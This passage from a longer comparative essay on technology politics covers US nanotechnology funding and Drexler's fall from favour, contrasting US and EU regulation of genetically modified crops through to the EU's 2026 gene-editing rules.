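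The political argument was already over. On 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange's publication date, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The act called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as ordinary chemistry allows. An earlier House version would have had the study cover the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed. The final law still called for a review of self-replicating machines as a possible danger. Congress thus accepted that Drexler's machines might need rules but gave his research programme no dedicated funding.

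The best evidence that the vision had persuaded someone comes from Smalley, who told Drexler in the 2003 exchange that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his own journey into nanotechnology. This supports Drexler's claim to have inspired the field, although Smalley had made his prize-winning discovery a year before the book appeared. The case that Drexler's vision produced the budget is weaker. By Roco's figures, governments in the United States, Japan and western Europe were each spending between $116 million and $126 million a year on nanotechnology by 1997. American officials could argue that their country might fall behind, and physical scientists wanted the kind of funding increase that medical research had been getting. Much of this work would probably have been funded under another name, but the vision gave scattered projects a single name and a future that a president could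 describe in a speech.

Once scientists had adopted the term "nanotechnology", they had a reason to distance themselves from Eric Drexler, who had popularized it. Their grants depended on public confidence, and Drexler was famous partly for a scenario in which machines consume the world. At a congressional hearing in April 2003, the chemist Vicki Colvin warned that public reaction to nanotechnology could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with modified crops in Europe.

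### One technology under two sets of rules

Breeders make a genetically modified crop by inserting selected DNA, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to certain insects. Regulators can ask whether the resulting plant is dangerous, or they can treat the use of genetic engineering as a reason for special checks. American policy took the first approach, called regulation by *product*, and European law took the second, called regulation by *process*.

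The United States decided how to regulate modified organisms largely out of public view. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes a dispute among officials in the 1980s. The White House science office and the Department of Agriculture wanted to promote the industry, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted new methods for assessing modified organisms. In 1984 the White House gave the question to a working group on economic policy that met in private. In its Coordinated Framework of 1986, the group declared existing laws sufficient. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration judged the first modified tomato as safe as an ordinary one and required no label.

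The crops then spread faster than public knowledge of them. The area planted with modified seed in the United States grew fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998, and farmers who planted it were saving money on pesticides and labour. In August 1999, only 33% of Americans knew that supermarkets sold modified food. Most had therefore not weighed the arguments for and against the crops, because they did not know there was a choice to make. In January of that year, 81% of people in a *Time* magazine poll had favoured mandatory labels, but Congress did not require any form of disclosure until 2016.

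In 1990, the EU adopted a law that required approval for the release of each modified organism, whatever its traits. The Commission's environment department, which was more sceptical of biotechnology than the research department, took the lead. The law did not stop sales at first. In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well.

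### "Frankenfood" and mad cow disease

Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined "Frankenfood", the most famous phrase against modified crops, in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 1992. It is almost ideal as a meme because it is short, funny and attached to a story everyone knows, yet it changed little in the United States. In Britain, newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein foods" in early 1999, and within months the main supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands. The phrase was essentially the same in both countries, so its wording cannot explain why it had far more effect in Britain.

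Many scholars look to mad cow disease to explain European distrust of modified crops. In 1990 the British agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the press to show that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Ansell and Vogel, in *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety*, counted 137 British deaths by the mid-2000s. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* calls mad cow disease the "chief culprit" in the loss of trust in science in Europe, though it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. When officials said that modified soya was safe, people had reason to recall the earlier assurances about beef.

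The dates support only part of this explanation. The EU passed its process-based law six years before the 1996 announcement, so the scandal cannot have caused it. British shoppers kept buying the tomato purée for about two years after the announcement. Their attitude changed only after American exporters began shipping modified soya mixed with ordinary soya, so people could not avoid it, and after a researcher claimed on television in August 1998 that modified potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists found serious faults in his work. Lost trust seems to have made Europeans ready to believe the warnings that campaigners and newspapers later gave.

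The scandal also explains how shoppers behaved better than it explains how governments did. Britain had by far the worst outbreak, but Tony Blair's government favoured modified crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labels and tracing. The five were enough to stop approvals, and the EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. People call this a *de facto* moratorium because no law established it.

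The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that bans by six European countries were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether modified foods were safe or whether the EU could require approval for each one. The ruling did not lead to widespread planting in Europe, and in 2015 the EU gave its members a clear legal right to ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or public policy. Europeans still grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize planted mostly in Spain, while more than 90% of American maize, soya and cotton is modified.

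### What two jurisdictions can show

The United States and Europe had the same modified crops, the same scientific journals and many of the same companies at the same time, so none of these can explain why the crops succeeded in the United States but had a different result in Europe. A historian who looked only at the United States could have concluded that the crops succeeded because they were useful and the evidence of danger was weak. Comparing the two places is like a simple experiment that keeps the technology constant while its surroundings change. But the surroundings were not assigned at random, and the two places differed in several ways at once.

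| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal starting point | Existing laws, from 1986 | A special approval law, from 1990 |
| Who could stop a crop | Federal agencies, mostly favourable | A minority of national governments |
| Recent food scandal | Nothing comparable | Mad cow disease |
| Farmers' stake | Large growers of maize, soya and cotton | Few growers of soya or cotton |
| Green parties in 1999 | No seats in Congress | In government in several countries, including France and Germany |
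| Retailers | Little pressure from shoppers | A few large chains that competed on trust |

Two cases are too few to decide between six explanations, but comparing countries within Europe helps a little. Spanish farmers, who had a serious problem with an insect called the corn borer, planted modified maize from 1998 under the same EU law that Austria used to ban it. This points to farmers' interests as the explanation, with governments restricting only the crops their farmers could do without. The EU's treatment of animal feed points the same way. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of it modified, and the EU lets them buy it without requiring a label on the meat.

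*The politics of precaution* finds that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that Europe's became stricter only afterwards. Europeans were therefore not simply more cautious by temperament. The same American public that accepted modified maize had earlier supported strict limits on pesticides and car exhausts.

### Europe changes its mind about some plants

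The two systems have recently moved closer together. Gene editing techniques such as CRISPR, described in 2012, let researchers make small changes at a chosen place in a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on modified organisms covered plants made this way. According to the European Commission, the EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026, which will apply from 17 July 2028. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls them the most radical change to European law on modified organisms in three decades.

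The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories of these plants. The first covers plants with limited changes that breeders could also have produced by conventional means, and the law treats them much like any other plant. Their seed bags must carry a label so that farmers can choose, and organic growers may not use the seeds. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the older rules, and national governments may still forbid farmers to grow them.

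The EU will now judge plants partly by the final product and partly by the process, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that it will judge only the final plant. A gene-edited plant that tolerates weedkiller cannot enter the first category, even though farmers may already grow weedkiller-tolerant plants bred through older kinds of mutation. American law does not fully follow its own principle either. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains that the Department of Agriculture regulates a plant mainly when its genetic engineering used material from a plant pest. A looser 2020 rule exempted many edited plants, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024, and the department returned to its earlier system.

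Seed companies had a strong interest in the European change. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes it as a model that global crop companies had long advocated, and reports that campaign groups see it as deregulation by the back door. But the same companies had wanted looser rules in 1999 and lost. The technology had changed since then, making it possible to present edited plants as a faster kind of ordinary breeding. The EU kept the old rules for crops with foreign genes, so the reform is poor evidence that Europeans now accept those crops. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate route to approval.

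The dispute continues. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said there was no evidence that the plants were harmless and announced a lawsuit, TASR's *Premiér* reported on 2 September. A group of farming associations also went to court, partly because some edited plants will be exempt from testing and labelling, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Gentechnikverordnung der EU* (2026).

### What recurs and what does not

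In all three cases, the winning side included groups with something to gain. Internet companies wanted protection from lawsuits, chemists wanted grants, and American farmers wanted cheaper weed control. Even in Europe, where the seed companies lost, supermarkets could protect their reputations at little cost by dropping genetically modified ingredients.

Governments also took only part of each vision. Congress shielded internet companies from liability but protected copyright, and it funded nanotechnology but not assemblers. European governments kept modified crops out of most fields but allowed them in animal feed. In each case, they left out the part that would have hurt an established industry or profession.

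In all three cases, how famous a phrase became was a poor guide to its effect. Barlow's declaration came after the law that did most of what he wanted. "Grey goo" became known around the world, but its main political effect was to damage the man who coined it. "Frankenfood" had little effect in America until Europeans took up the idea.

A sudden scandal mattered only for crops, and only in Europe. The public's role also differed. Shoppers could refuse to buy modified food, and supermarkets noticed within weeks. Nobody could boycott a nanotechnology research grant, and most early internet users wanted more of the internet. Closeness to power also had different effects. Barlow's circle kept its place in the vision of the internet it had promoted, while Drexler lost his place in the vision of nanotechnology he had promoted to scientists with stronger claims to funding.

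The three cases are also not fully independent. Colvin's warning in 2003 shows that nanotechnology's supporters wanted to avoid what had happened to modified crops, so part of the difference between the two may be due to the nanotechnology industry learning from the crop industry.
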